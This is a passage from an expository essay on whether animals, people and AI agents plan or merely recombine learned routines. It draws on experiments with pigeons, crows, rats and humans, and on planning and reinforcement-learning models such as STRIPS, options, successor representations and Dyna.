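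This test separates recombining routines from knowing why the combination works. Pushing either box had earned food, so recombination alone should lead the bird to push both about equally. The boxes differ only in what the bird could do with them once they were under the banana, which matters only to a bird that takes the next step into account. The outdated source folder separates C from D in the same way. *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* (2016) reports something similar in New Caledonian crows, which did not attend to an object's weight when they spontaneously dropped stones.

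But a bird might plan and still choose the wrong box if it hadn't learned that a pigeon can't stand on prongs. The birds had practised standing on other boxes, but never on the two blue ones. Cook and Fowler accept that practice standing on the flat blue box might have helped, but reply that the need for such practice is partly their point.

A bird planning from incomplete knowledge would probably have pushed one box straight to the banana, tried to climb it, and gone back for the other if that didn't work. These birds moved both boxes about, often away from the banana. About nine in ten of their movements went the right way when there was one box, but when there were two, usually about half of their movements of the useful box did. A second box could easily disrupt a chain of triggered actions, because it keeps triggering pushing when the bird should be climbing, but it should disrupt a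 plan less. The loss of direction is therefore probably better evidence against planning than the lack of preference, though it comes from only two birds.

### Crows that pull up strings

Some birds can get meat hanging on a long string at their first attempt. They pull up some string, step on it to hold it, and pull again. Some researchers take this as a sign that the bird imagines the result beforehand. *Kea (Nestor notabilis) fail a loose-string connectivity task* (2021) describes a simpler explanation, the perceptual-motor feedback loop. In this account, a bird new to strings tries various actions and repeats one that brings the food closer, so it only has to watch the food.

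If string pulling depends on seeing the food move closer, a bird that can't see this should do worse. In *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling*, Taylor, Medina and colleagues (2010) restricted what New Caledonian crows could see as they pulled. Crows that had pulled strings before made more mistakes than usual, and beginners either failed or learned by trial and error. With a mirror beside the apparatus, two beginners did as well as the experienced crows.

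Taylor, Knaebe and Gray (2012), in *An end to insight?*, then gave crows and people a new version with horizontal strings. According to the Royal Society's *Crows do not plan their clever tricks*, two strings each had meat at the far end, but one had a visible 10-centimetre gap. The people succeeded, while no individual crow showed a significant preference for the unbroken string. As with the prongs, a crow could plan and still choose badly if it didn't know how strings work. The result may also apply only to strings, since the same species has solved tool problems in which some steps were out of sight.

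Feedback of this kind depends on visible progress, but many detours begin by leading away from the goal. Kohler's dog had to turn away from the food to get out of the blind alley. To account for such cases without planning, the theory must explain how a step that brings no benefit by itself can become worth taking.

### Choosing a tool hours before using it

Johan Lind, who studies animal behaviour at Stockholm University, offers one. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, describes an animal that stores two kinds of value. One is the value $v_{S \to B}$ of doing $B$ when it perceives $S$. The other is the value $w_S$ that perceiving $S$ has acquired through experience. When the animal perceives $S$, does $B$ and then perceives $S'$, both values change:

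$$\Delta v_{S \to B} = \alpha_v \left( u_{S'} + w_{S'} - v_{S \to B} \right)$$

$$\Delta w_S = \alpha_w \left( u_{S'} + w_{S'} - w_S \right)$$

$\Delta$ means the change in a value, and $\alpha_v$ and $\alpha_w$ are learning rates. $u_{S'}$ is the inborn value of $S'$, which is high for food and zero for a tool. The animal usually does whatever has the highest $v$, but sometimes tries something else.

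Suppose an ape sees a tool, picks it up, sees an apparatus, uses the tool on it and gets food worth 10. Both learning rates are 0.1 and all learned values start at 0. On the first trial, picking up the tool leads only to the sight of the apparatus, which is worth nothing yet, so the value of picking up the tool stays at 0. Using the tool leads to food, so the value of using it rises by $0.1 \times (10 + 0 - 0) = 1$. By the second equation, the value of seeing the apparatus also rises by 1.

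On the second trial, picking up the tool leads to the sight of the apparatus, which is now worth 1. The value of picking up the tool therefore rises by $0.1 \times (0 + 1 - 0) = 0.1$, and so does the value of seeing it. On the third trial, the value of picking up the tool rises to 0.28, because the apparatus is now worth 1.9. The ape comes to pick up the tool because of food that it gets later, but it never predicts the food, or even the apparatus, and has no record that one leads to the other.

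Without the second equation, the value of picking up the tool would stay at 0. With it, a part of a solution that brings no food survives if it leads to a sight that has acquired value, which answers Kohler's objection that nothing would preserve such a part. This is model-free control in the previous section's terms, and Q-learning without discounting gives the same numbers here.

Lind then simulated two well-known studies of planning. In 2006 Mulcahy and Call taught orangutans and bonobos to get food from an apparatus with a tool. They blocked the apparatus, let each ape choose from one useful tool and three useless objects, and sent it to another room. The ape could return after an hour, or 14 hours in one test, and use the tool if it had taken it. In 2017 Kabadayi and Osvath, two of the researchers who counted the detour studies, ran a similar study with ravens. The useful object was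 a stone to put into an apparatus or a bottle cap to give to a person, and the delay was usually 15 minutes or 17 hours. In some tests the objects included a small piece of food, which the ravens had to pass up to get better food with the tool.

The simulated animals chose the useful object more often than chance, as the real ones had. The ravens did better than the apes in the simulation too. Lind attributes this to their training, since they had more practice in some tasks and had already learned that the useless objects brought no reward. The delay makes little difference in the model, because the tool keeps its acquired value as long as the animal remembers it. The simulated ravens passed up the small piece of food because the tool had acquired a higher value. When Lind removed the second equation, the simulated animals no longer learned to choose the tool.

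### Objections

An obvious objection to the pigeon experiments is that the training builds in the answer. The researchers started from the solution, taught the birds its parts, and eliminated behaviours that would interfere. After what seemed to be the right training, Bird 2B failed until Cook and Fowler changed how it learned to push.

Epstein and colleagues reply that nobody taught the birds to push the box towards the banana, and that the birds had even learned not to push when the spot was absent. The sequence was new. They add that chimpanzees and children have probably had similar experiences before they solve such problems. This could well be true, but as Cook and Fowler note, little is known about what Kohler's chimpanzees had done with boxes before. The experiments show that the right few routines can produce a new solution, but an animal outside the laboratory has many more routines,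 most of them irrelevant to the problem it faces.

*New Caledonian crows can interconnect behaviors learned in different contexts* (Neves Filho, Knaus and Taylor, 2019) reviews evidence that recombination breaks down easily. Capuchin monkeys learned to join two pieces of a tool in an experimental chamber and to rake in food with a tool in their living quarters. They did not combine the two skills in their living quarters until they had learned both there. Rats that learned to dig and to climb stairs could combine these skills to reach food through a hidden tunnel. But four rats tried the problem after learning only one skill, and failed. After they learned the other skill, only one solved the problem, and it did so gradually.

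These limits fit the view that the situation triggers each part, since a planner should be able to use a skill regardless of where it learned it. They also make recombination seem a weaker explanation of flexible behaviour in general. The crows did better, although they had learned their routines in different places and for different rewards. One fetched a stone from another cage and used it to get food the first time it faced the problem. Others succeeded after failing and then learning one more routine. Crows may therefore combine routines differently from rats and monkeys.

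A different objection to Lind's model is that it may reproduce the results without describing what caused them. Lind claims only that nobody can rule out associative learning, the kind his equations describe, as the explanation of the two studies. That modest claim seems right. He compared his model with a simpler learning model but not with a planning model, which might have fitted just as well. He also had to guess what the animals had learned earlier.

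The simulation fit the data worst in a test that Mulcahy and Call had designed to exclude conditioning. Apes got food for bringing the tool back, without using it. Two new apes brought it back in only 2 of 16 trials, fewer than in the simulation. Lind thinks the long delay hid the connection between the tool and the food, and he also considers the result hard to interpret.

Lind's model also does less recombining than Epstein's pigeons did. Both the real and the simulated animals had already practised taking a tool and using it, and the test only added a delay between the two. Lind accepts that such models cannot imagine different outcomes or reorganise what they have learned. The models would fail in the maze where Tolman and Honzik's rats avoided a path before they had found it blocked. A useful experiment with the apes and ravens would be to spoil the food between training and the choice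 of tool. An animal that chose by stored values would still take the tool, while one that foresaw the spoiled food would have less reason to.

In 1984 the psychologist Pastore complained that Epstein had ignored his earlier work with a canary, which Pastore thought had solved problems like Kohler's. Epstein (1984) replied in *Pigeons, canaries and problem-solving* that the canary had needed 25 rewarded trials to move its box smoothly to the right place, whereas his pigeons had succeeded the first time they faced the problem. Ellen and Pate (1986) challenged Epstein's evidence and concepts in *Is Insight Merely Response Chaining?*, but concluded that the dispute came down to attitudes and that experiments could not settle it. This now looks too pessimistic, because the two sides make different predictions about the two-box test, even if its results are not decisive.

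A harder problem for Epstein is how far he extends his view. In *Simulation Research in Analysis of Behavior*, Epstein (1986) describes a two-year-old girl who can't reach a marble under a couch. She looks around the room, then suddenly grabs a magazine and knocks the marble out with it. He doubts that calling this insight or reasoning explains anything. In *Why Private Events Are Associative*, Epstein (2009) suggests that thinking itself is "covert autochaining", in which one unspoken response triggers the next.

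But the girl might run through such a chain before she moves, from the magazine to the marble rolling out, and reach for the magazine because of how the chain ends. She would then be choosing a new course for the outcome she expects, which is adaptive replanning. In that case, Epstein's theory would describe how planning works, and recombination would be part of planning, not a substitute for it.

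## The view that planning is itself recombination

People who build planning programs would say that planning in general is recombination. Since about 1970, most such programs have started with steps that someone supplied or the program learned, then searched for an order that leads from the present situation to the goal. On this view, agent C's having already learned to search disks and build folders can't count against calling its detour replanning, because every plan consists of steps the planner already had.

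### Steps with known effects

In 1971, Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute described STRIPS, a program that made plans for Shakey, a wheeled robot that moved between rooms and pushed boxes. STRIPS kept a list of facts about Shakey's surroundings and an operator for each thing Shakey could do. An operator has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the robot can act, and effects, the facts that the action makes true or false. For example, Shakey could push a box through a doorway only if the box was by the door and Shakey was next to the box. Afterwards, the box was in the next room and no longer in the old one.

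Let $S$ be the set of facts that hold now. If $S$ includes all the preconditions of an action $a$, then taking $a$ leads to a new set of facts:

$$S' = (S \setminus \text{Del}(a)) \cup \text{Add}(a)$$

Here $\text{Del}(a)$ is the set of facts that $a$ makes false and $\text{Add}(a)$ is the set it makes true. The program removes the first set from the current facts and adds the second. The result is another set of facts, so the program can apply more operators to it and find out where a whole sequence leads before the robot moves. STRIPS compared the goal with the current facts and picked an operator whose effects would remove some of the difference, instead of trying every sequence. If that operator's preconditions didn't hold yet, they became the next goal.

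The sights that trigger agent C's two routines are something like preconditions, but C has no record of the routines' effects. It can't tell that a build would leave the library usable until it has built the folder. If C also had a record of the effects and a way to apply them in sequence, it could plan with the same two routines.

### A search through 64 sequences

Suppose agent D has four routines and considers sequences of three. D remembers that an older project left the library's source code somewhere on the disk, but not where. The download cache holds an old package file, which is a ready-to-install copy of the library. Building now means making a new package file, and installing it is a separate step.

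| Routine | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Search the disk | none | D knows where the source folder is |
| Build | D knows where the source folder is | The machine has an up-to-date package file |
| Install the newest package file | The machine has a package file | The library is installed, in that file's version |
| Patch: copy the missing function from the source folder into the installed library | D knows where the source folder is, and the installed copy lacks the function | The installed copy has the function |

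With four choices at each of three steps, there are $4^3 = 64$ sequences. Half of them begin with building or patching, and D can discard those 32 immediately because it doesn't have the folder's location. Another 16 fail at a later step. For example, search, patch, install fails because there is nothing to patch after the search.

That leaves 16 sequences that D could carry out. D works out the final facts for each and checks whether the library would have the function that the script calls. In 13 cases it would not. Searching twice and then installing, for instance, gives D the old copy. Three sequences leave the library usable:

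- search, build, install
- search, install, patch
- install, search, patch

Building gives a clean, current copy, while patching only adds one new function to an old copy, so D would probably build if its goal went beyond getting the script to run.

Suppose the compiler, the program that does the building, is broken, and D loses the build routine. The three remaining routines make 27 sequences of three, and the preconditions allow ten of them. Two of those ten leave the library usable, both by installing the old copy and patching it. D had no use for the old copy while it could build, but that copy is now a step towards a usable library. D finds this route by the same search as before, so it needs no fallback for a broken compiler. B's list would not help, because it ends with building. C would search the disk, see the folder and try to build it. If the error message then named the compiler,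 C would search the disk for it.

D's repertoire limits it too. If D loses the search routine and keeps the other three, the only sequence left is to install the old copy three times. A planner can get round an obstacle only when some combination of its routines would do it, but it can find any such combination if its list of effects is right and it has time to look. Time soon becomes a problem, since ten routines can form a million sequences of six.

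### Stored plans and learned skills

A planner can search less by keeping plans that worked. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) extended STRIPS to do this. After solving a problem, the program replaced the particular rooms and boxes in the plan with blanks and stored the whole plan as a single operator with its own preconditions and effects. It could later use all or part of the stored plan as one step in a longer plan. D could store "search, build, install" and then install a library from source code with one choice instead of three.

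Adding one stored operator to D's four routines raises the number of possible three-step sequences from 64 to 125, so a program that stores every plan may end up searching more than before.

When Shakey ran a stored plan, the program that carried it out checked before each action which remaining part of the plan suited the current situation. It could skip a step that chance had made unnecessary or repeat one that had failed. The repetition might look like agent A's, but the program repeated a step only because the rest of the plan still needed its effect.

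Kristian Hammond's CHEF (1986), a program that wrote recipes for Szechuan dishes, relied on old plans even more. Asked for beef with broccoli, it took a recipe for beef with green beans and swapped the vegetable. In simulation, the broccoli came out soggy because it had cooked in the liquid from the meat. CHEF identified the cause, changed the recipe to cook the two separately, and stored the lesson for similar dishes. Researchers call this case-based planning. Nearly all of the new recipe came from the old one, and CHEF made the one real change in response to a predicted failure.

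In STRIPS, an action always has the effects on its list. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, allowed for uncertain results, and for skills that an agent has learned from rewards. They define an option as a skill with three parts: the situations in which the agent can start it, a rule for what to do while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. An agent with a model of its options can calculate the value of a situation $s$ as

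$$V(s) = \max_{o} \left[ r(s,o) + \sum_{s'} p(s,o,s') \, V(s') \right]$$

Here $o$ is an option and $r(s,o)$ is the reward the agent expects while $o$ runs. $p(s,o,s')$ is the probability that $o$ ends in situation $s'$, scaled down for the time it takes. The equation is much like the one for model-based control, with a whole skill in place of a single action. In one of their examples, an agent moves through four connected rooms on a grid, and its options take it to the doorways. Information about the goal spreads one square at a time when the agent plans with single steps, but one room at a time when it plans with the options.

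The policy inside an option can be purely habitual. An agent could learn to reach a doorway by Q-learning, without learning where any single step leads, and still choose to go to the doorway because of what lies beyond it. Agent C's routines could be options of this kind, but C has no mechanism for choosing between them.

### Goals that select habits

People and rats may work this way. *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2013) describes a habit as a sequence of actions that has fused into one unit. Someone deciding between two restaurants might choose the one across the road. That choice triggers a road-crossing habit. The person walks to the crossing, looks left and crosses without deciding on each action, then starts choosing again when it is time to read the menu.

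Dezfouli and Balleine tested this with a version of the two-choice game that Kool and colleagues describe. Fifteen people played 270 rounds each. In their version, players made both choices with the same two keys. The first press brought up one of two slot machines, and the second press played it. Each key had a usual machine, which it brought up 70 per cent of the time. The machine paid off with a probability of 0.7 or 0.2, depending on the key pressed to play it, and these odds changed occasionally without warning.

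In some rounds, a person who has just won by pressing left and then right presses left again but gets the other machine. Someone who decides at each step has no special reason to press right, because the win came from a different machine, but people tended to press right anyway. They did this after a win if they had also repeated the first key, so they were not just favouring a key that had won. They were also faster when they repeated the pair. In an analysis that split the second presses by speed, people repeated the pair only when they made the second press within about 0.44 seconds.

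The experiment is fairly good evidence that people run pairs of actions as units, though it had only 15 participants. It doesn't establish that people choose a pair for its expected result, because, as Dezfouli and Balleine accept, a stored value for the whole pair would produce the same choices.

*Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) describes an experiment in which rats learned two sequences of actions for different rewards. After one reward was devalued, the rats performed its sequence less often, although the individual actions seemed insensitive to the change. By the usual test, each action was a habit, but the sequence as a whole was goal-directed.

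Rats can also carry on with a sequence when it no longer makes sense. Dezfouli and Balleine (2019), in *Learning the structure of the world*, trained eight rats to press two levers in turn, with a steady or a blinking light after the first press to show which lever would earn food next. In later test sessions, the wrong light came on in a fifth of the trials. Rats that had just earned food by pressing left and then right, and had pressed left again, tended to press right even when the light meant that right would earn nothing. The effect was modest and did not appear in versions of the experiment with other settings, so rats probably combine presses into a unit only under some kinds of training.

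If habits are sequences that a goal selects, as Dezfouli and Balleine propose, there may be no need for the stored values of single actions that Daw and colleagues proposed. Some psychologists think this claims too much for sequences. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, point out that the original game can't settle the question. A player who runs a pair of presses as a unit learns only that the pair ended in a win, not which machine produced it, and so may repeat the first press for a reason unrelated to its stored value. They changed the rewards to a range from −5 to 5 points and made the final screen show which machine and key had produced the reward. When a good reward came from the machine that the first press rarely led to, a player who plans with whole pairs should then switch to the key that usually leads there. The 96 people they analysed still tended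 to repeat a first press that had earned a good reward, and these people also ran pairs as units, as in the earlier experiment.

Morris and Cushman conclude that people plan with learned sequences and also choose single actions by stored value. This seems to be the best reading of the evidence so far, though their argument depends on people noticing and using what the final screen shows.

If goals can select habits, the timing of a test matters. An experimenter who changes a fact while a sequence is running may see the agent ignore the change and wrongly conclude that it never chose the sequence for its result. In the package-server example, the experimenter should wait no later than the agent's choice of route to tell it that the user no longer needs the library, rather than telling it halfway through the build.

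### People who stop looking

Someone with a stored method may also fail to look for a better one. Abraham Luchins showed this in *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942), in which he asked people to measure out amounts of water with three jars. In one problem the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target was 100. It can be solved by filling the largest jar, then pouring off 21 units once and 3 units twice. The same method solved the next few problems.

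The next problem had jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The practised method works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but it is much easier to fill the 23-unit jar and pour off 3. Most people who had practised kept to the long method, while those who had not nearly always used the short one. A later problem had jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. The long method wrongly gives 42, but 28 − 3 = 25. Many people who had practised failed to solve this problem, although it was easy for those who had not.

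The long method produced the 20 units Luchins asked for, so people could have chosen it for its result. Many planning programs likewise stop at the first sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Choosing a course for its expected result therefore doesn't require comparing it with every alternative, or even with an obvious one.

The 25-unit problem is harder for planning theory to explain. A planner whose stored method gives 42 should go back to considering single steps, and the answer takes only two pours. Perhaps people did go back but kept trying variations on the long method. Still, adults who can certainly plan got stuck on a problem that people without the practice found easy. An agent that seems rigid in one test may just have had too much recent practice with one solution.

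*Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* reports that learning a sequence made people faster and more accurate when the sequence suited their current goal, and that repetition alone strengthened the habit.

### Crows and tools they cannot see

If animals plan by recombining steps, they should be able to join steps that they can't see all at once. New Caledonian crows are good candidates for testing this because they use tools in the wild. Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, gave seven crows problems that required using one tool to get another, with up to three tools in a row. Five crows used tools in sequence, four of them on their first trial.

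In Wimpenny and colleagues' first experiment, three crows that had practised pulling tools out of tubes with their beaks immediately solved problems that required using one tool to get another. Three crows without this practice used one tool to get another in only 4 of their first 20 trials combined, and they got no food. The researchers saw no firm evidence of human-like planning, since the practised crows could have been chaining learned steps. But this practice would help a planner too, because a planner needs to know what each step does.

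The crows in that study could see all the parts of the problem at once. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) put each stage in a separate compartment of a wooden screen, so that a crow could see only one at a time. The crow had a minute to look at all the compartments, then got a starting tool and had to go straight to the right one.

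In the stick problem, the crow started with a short stick, and the meat was in a box that opened only when a stone dropped into it. One compartment had a stone in a tube, which the crow could pull out with the stick. Another had a long stick, which was useless for the box. The stone problem reversed the tools' roles, so the crow started with a stone and had to use it to release a long stick, which it needed to reach meat in a tube. To pass, a crow had to get 16 of 20 trials right.

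| Test | Crows tested | Crows that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, stick problem | 14 | 11 |
| Experiment 1, stone problem | 14 | 4 |
| Experiment 2, both problems mixed with a shortcut | 8 | 4 |
| Experiment 3, stick problem | 3 | 3, all within 20 trials |
| Experiment 3, stone problem | 3 | none within 20 trials, 1 within 60 |

Four crows passed the first stick problem with five or fewer errors, and one of them made none. But a crow could solve both problems in Experiment 1 by following a simple rule of going to the tool that differs from the one in its beak. Experiment 2 added trials in which this rule fails. The crow started with a stone, the food was in the box that a stone opens, and the other two compartments held sticks, so the crow had to ignore the sticks and go straight to the food. Three crows passed within 39 trials, a fourth took 69, and the crow that had made no errors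 in Experiment 1 failed.

In Experiment 3, the same kind of tool was in both a tube and a box, and the crow had to choose the one it could open. Three crows did this with the stick right away, scoring 18, 17 and 16 out of 20. They could have used a simple rule here too, since they had learned long before that sticks go into tubes and stones go into boxes. But the same rule would have solved the stone problem, which the crows did badly on. Gruber and colleagues suggest that holding a stone may take more attention, because these birds use sticks but not stones in the wild, or that a stone is harder to plan from. Either explanation could be right, but neither has independent support, and a bird that understood the whole sequence should have solved the stone problem too.

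An associative theorist would attribute the crows' choices to their training. Before the experiments, the crows learned to choose between a stick and a stone for an apparatus that was out of sight. They made an average of 8 errors before passing when the tools were side by side, and 30.7 when the tools were in separate compartments. After this practice, the memory of a box might make a stone attractive, and the memory of a tube might make a stick attractive. If Lind's equations can treat remembered sights like present ones, a crow that remembers the box would head for the stone without working out what comes next. It would still have to remember what was in each compartment, which is more than Epstein's pigeons had to do but less than planning a sequence.

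Gruber and colleagues call their evidence conclusive, which seems too strong for a result that depends on three or four birds in the harder tests and largely disappears in the mirror image. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, use the same word for it in arguing that association can't explain everything birds do, though Taylor also worked on the crow study. The study does make it unlikely that each step came from what the crow could see at the time.

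A follow-up used different tools and longer delays. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, showed each crow an apparatus with food in it. Five minutes later, in another room, the crow could take one of five objects, and ten minutes after that it could return to the apparatus. The crows first learned this routine with a tube that needed a stick. In the test, the apparatus was either a box that needed a stone or a dispenser that needed a hook. A crow that took whatever had earned the most food in this routine would have taken the stick.

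Nine crows began the training and four reached the test. In 10 trials, one crow chose the right tool 9 times, two chose it 7 times and the fourth chose it 3 times. Guessing would give about 2. Since the right tool changed with the apparatus, a single stored value for each tool can't explain these choices. But the crows had learned beforehand which tool went with which apparatus, so remembering the apparatus might have been enough to bring the matching tool to mind.

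Boeckle and colleagues admit that they tested few birds and can't completely rule out associative learning. They propose removing or destroying the apparatus in front of the crow before it chooses among the five objects. A crow that wants the tool for the reward it will bring would then take the small piece of apple instead. A crow that responds to the memory of the apparatus would probably still take the tool.

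### Why the combination was chosen

Without some further condition, the argument that plans consist of old parts would imply that Kohler's hens were planning. They ran back and forth along the wire by putting familiar steps together in an order they had probably never used before. D's search differs in that D chose one of 16 combinations because of how it would end.

The view must therefore require that the agent select the combination for its expected result. CHEF meets this condition, as does someone who crosses the road out of habit to reach a restaurant, but C does not. The pigeons probably didn't meet it either, since they pushed a box they couldn't stand on about as readily as one they could. The crows may meet it, but nobody has yet tested this by removing the apparatus.

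The condition applies to how the agent selects a combination, not to how the combination comes to mind, so an agent could meet it even if its ideas came from the kind of chain that Epstein describes. Suppose C gained a single check: before building a folder, it predicted whether the build would leave the library usable, and did nothing if it would not. C would then leave the outdated folder alone and stop when the user no longer needed the library. It would be choosing its detour for the result, although it would consider only one detour at a time and never think of patching the old copy.

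## The view that flexibility comes in degrees

If agent C made one check before building, it would be more flexible than it is now but less flexible than D. Some researchers on human decision-making think that people are often in a similar position, because there is a range of methods between looking up a stored value and searching through consequences. They would ask which changes C could have adjusted to, rather than whether its detour was habit or planning.

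*Predictive representations* (2024) explains why such a range should exist. An agent that stores some answers in advance does less work when it chooses, but "only certain queries can be accurately answered". Different methods store different answers, so they go wrong after different changes.

### A table of what usually follows

The clearest example is the successor representation, which the neuroscientist Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. The agent doesn't store how good a situation is. It stores how often it expects to visit every other situation from there, and counts later visits for less:

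$$M(s,s') = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, I(s_t = s') \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

Here $s$ is where the agent starts, and $s_t$ is where it is after $t$ steps. $I(s_t = s')$ is 1 if that place is $s'$ and 0 if it isn't, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $E$ means the average over what might happen if the agent goes on behaving as it usually does. To get the value of a situation, the agent multiplies each expected visit by the reward now available there and adds up the results:

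$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s') \, R(s')$$

Imagine a rat in a small building. The left door leads through a west hall to a larder with a reward of 10. The right door leads through an east hall to a shed with a reward of 1. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the rat's table looks like this, with a separate row for each door:

| Starting from | West hall | East hall | Larder | Shed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
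| The start, going left | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| The start, going right | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| West hall | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| East hall | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Going left is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and going right is worth 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, so the rat goes left.

Now someone swaps the two rewards and lets the rat discover this by putting it straight into the larder and the shed. The table of visits is still correct. The rat multiplies it by the new rewards, gets 0.81 for left and 8.1 for right, and goes right the next time it is at the start. A model-free rat has stored 8.1 for the left door and 0.81 for the right. Being put in the larder and the shed doesn't change those numbers, so it goes left.

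Next, the rewards go back to where they were and someone changes the links instead. The west hall now opens into the shed and the east hall into the larder. The rat explores from the two halls but never from the start. After each step from $s$ to $s'$, it adjusts one row of its table:

$$M(s,\cdot) \leftarrow M(s,\cdot) + \alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_s + \gamma M(s',\cdot) - M(s,\cdot)\right]$$

The dot stands for all the columns, and $\mathbf{1}_s$ is a row with a 1 in the column for $s$ and 0 elsewhere. Because the rat updates only the row for the state it is leaving, it corrects the rows for the halls but not those for the doors. It still expects to reach the larder by going left, so it goes left and ends up in the shed. A model-based rat knows that the left door leads to the west hall and that the west hall now leads to the shed. It calculates a value of 0.81 for left and 8.1 for right, so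 it goes right.

The rat with the table recovers slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1, its stored value for left is still 3.35 after ten disappointing trips. In this example that value falls towards 0.81 but never below the 0.81 stored for right, so the rat would find the larder again only if something other than the stored values led it to try the right door.

### Why a blocked route is the harder change

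A barrier in a passage changes what leads to what, and so does a package server going down. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) simulated this kind of change and changes in reward in a grid maze. In the first simulation, an agent built its table by wandering at random. They then repeatedly placed it on a square that now held a reward. When returned to the start, the agent immediately took the shortest path to that square.

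In the second simulation, a barrier appeared on the shortest path after the agent had learned it. Russek and colleagues placed the agent next to the barrier until it learned that it couldn't get through. This changed only the row for that square in the agent's table. When the agent set out from the starting square, it walked towards the barrier again, while a fully model-based agent took the detour. None of the wide range of settings they tried, such as different learning rates, let the agent with the table pass the test.

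Tolman and Honzik's rats did better, since most avoided the medium path after one collision on the short one. A rat with only a successor table would have lowered its predictions for the path it had just run and then tried the medium one. Russek and colleagues similarly conclude from the early maze experiments that such a table could account for much, but not all, of the behaviour that psychologists have called model-based.

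They therefore propose a second method, in which the agent remembers the single links and rebuilds the table from them before each choice. The agent can then cope with a barrier. But when it rebuilds the table, it assumes it will turn the same way as before at every later junction, so it can still misjudge a route that is good only if it turns differently further on.

### Changed rewards and changed links in people

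The successor representation predicts that an agent will adjust to a changed reward but not to a changed link between states. A model-free agent adjusts to neither, and a planner adjusts to both. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers have traditionally taken success at either adjustment as a sign of model-based learning.

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested the prediction with two experiments. In the first, 58 people each played 20 games. They watched two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward, and rated which opening picture led to more reward. Then they saw only the later pictures. In eight games, the two rewards had changed places. In another eight, the final pictures had changed places, which changed the links between pictures. In the other four, nothing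 had changed. Finally, they rated the opening pictures again.

People shifted their ratings towards the better sequence after both kinds of change, but further after a change of rewards. The difference between changed rewards and changed links (t = 2.89) was modest compared with the difference between changed links and no change (t = 9.05). A t value measures a difference against how much it varies from person to person. People also took longer to answer after the links had changed, perhaps because they were doing extra work.

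The second experiment was partly meant to rule out the alternative explanation that links are simply harder to relearn than rewards. In it, 88 people steered a figure through the rooms of a castle, choosing a door in the first room, then one in the second, and collecting a reward in the third. In one game, the reward in a final room rose, so that the door people had been avoiding in the first room became the better one. In another, the available doors in the second rooms changed. In a third, no door changed, but a large reward appeared in a final room that people had previously had no reason to enter. To collect it, they had to change their choices in both the first and second rooms.

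Only a reward changes in the third game, but an agent with a successor table should still fail, because its table predicts the visits that followed from its old choices. People did about as badly in that game as when the doors changed. The odds that they switched to the right first door were about 2.2 times higher after the simple reward change than after the door change, and about 1.9 times higher than in the third game. In all three games they switched more often than when nothing relevant had changed. Difficulty learning links can't explain their poor results in the third game, so the successor representation seems to be part of how people choose.

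Momennejad and colleagues fitted several models to these results, and only a mix of a successor table and full planning worked. That fit alone is weak support, since the mixed model had two adjustable parameters and the others had one, and they fitted it to averages across people. The uneven response is better evidence because no setting of a pure planner or a pure successor table produces it. Neither result shows whether any one person is flexible to an intermediate degree. In the castle, each person made a single choice after each change, and an intermediate average could come from some people planning fully and others not at all.

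### Learning from replayed steps

Dyna, the replay method Jensen describes, gets flexibility differently. The agent chooses actions using stored values, but between choices it updates those values by replaying remembered steps.

After the links have changed, a model-free rat that has explored from the halls has learned that the west hall is worth 0.9 and the east hall 9, but it still has 8.1 stored for the left door and 0.81 for the right. If it rests, one replay of going left into the west hall moves the value of left a tenth of the way towards 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, down to 7.37. One replay of going right raises the value of right to 1.54. After six replays of each, left is worth 4.68 and right 4.23. After seven, left is worth 4.30 and right 4.61, so the rat changes its choice.

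Someone who tested this rat after three replays would say that it acts out of habit, but after ten replays, which take only a few more moments of rest, they would say that it plans.

*Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (Gershman, Markman and Otto, 2014) reports four experiments that tested for this effect in students. The students first learned that one picture led to a green screen and another to a blue one. Next, choosing the picture linked to green paid 2 cents and choosing the one linked to blue paid 1 cent, and the round ended there. Nearly everyone came to prefer the picture linked to green. Then the students started on the coloured screens, where green paid 1 or 2 cents and blue paid 10 or 25. In the last phase they chose between the original two pictures again, without seeing what they earned.

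Some students also had to count high-pitched tones during the third phase, which left them less attention for anything else. The table shows how often students chose the blue picture before and after learning what the screens paid.

| Experiment and condition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no counting | 12% | 56% |
| 1, counting | 11% | 41% |
| 2, no counting, 30 rounds on the screens | 12% | 53% |
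| 2, counting, 30 rounds | 13% | 33% |
| 2, no counting, 50 rounds | 11% | 45% |
| 2, counting, 50 rounds | 10% | 54% |
| 3, counting, no rest | 12% | 40% |
| 3, counting, then three minutes of rest | 11% | 54% |

Counting tones reduced the shift towards blue, but either 20 more rounds or a short rest with piano music made up for the reduction. In the fourth experiment, students counted tones during the last phase instead. Counting should have interfered if they were planning then, but it made no detectable difference. This suggests that the students had already changed the value of the blue picture before they were asked to choose, as Dyna predicts.

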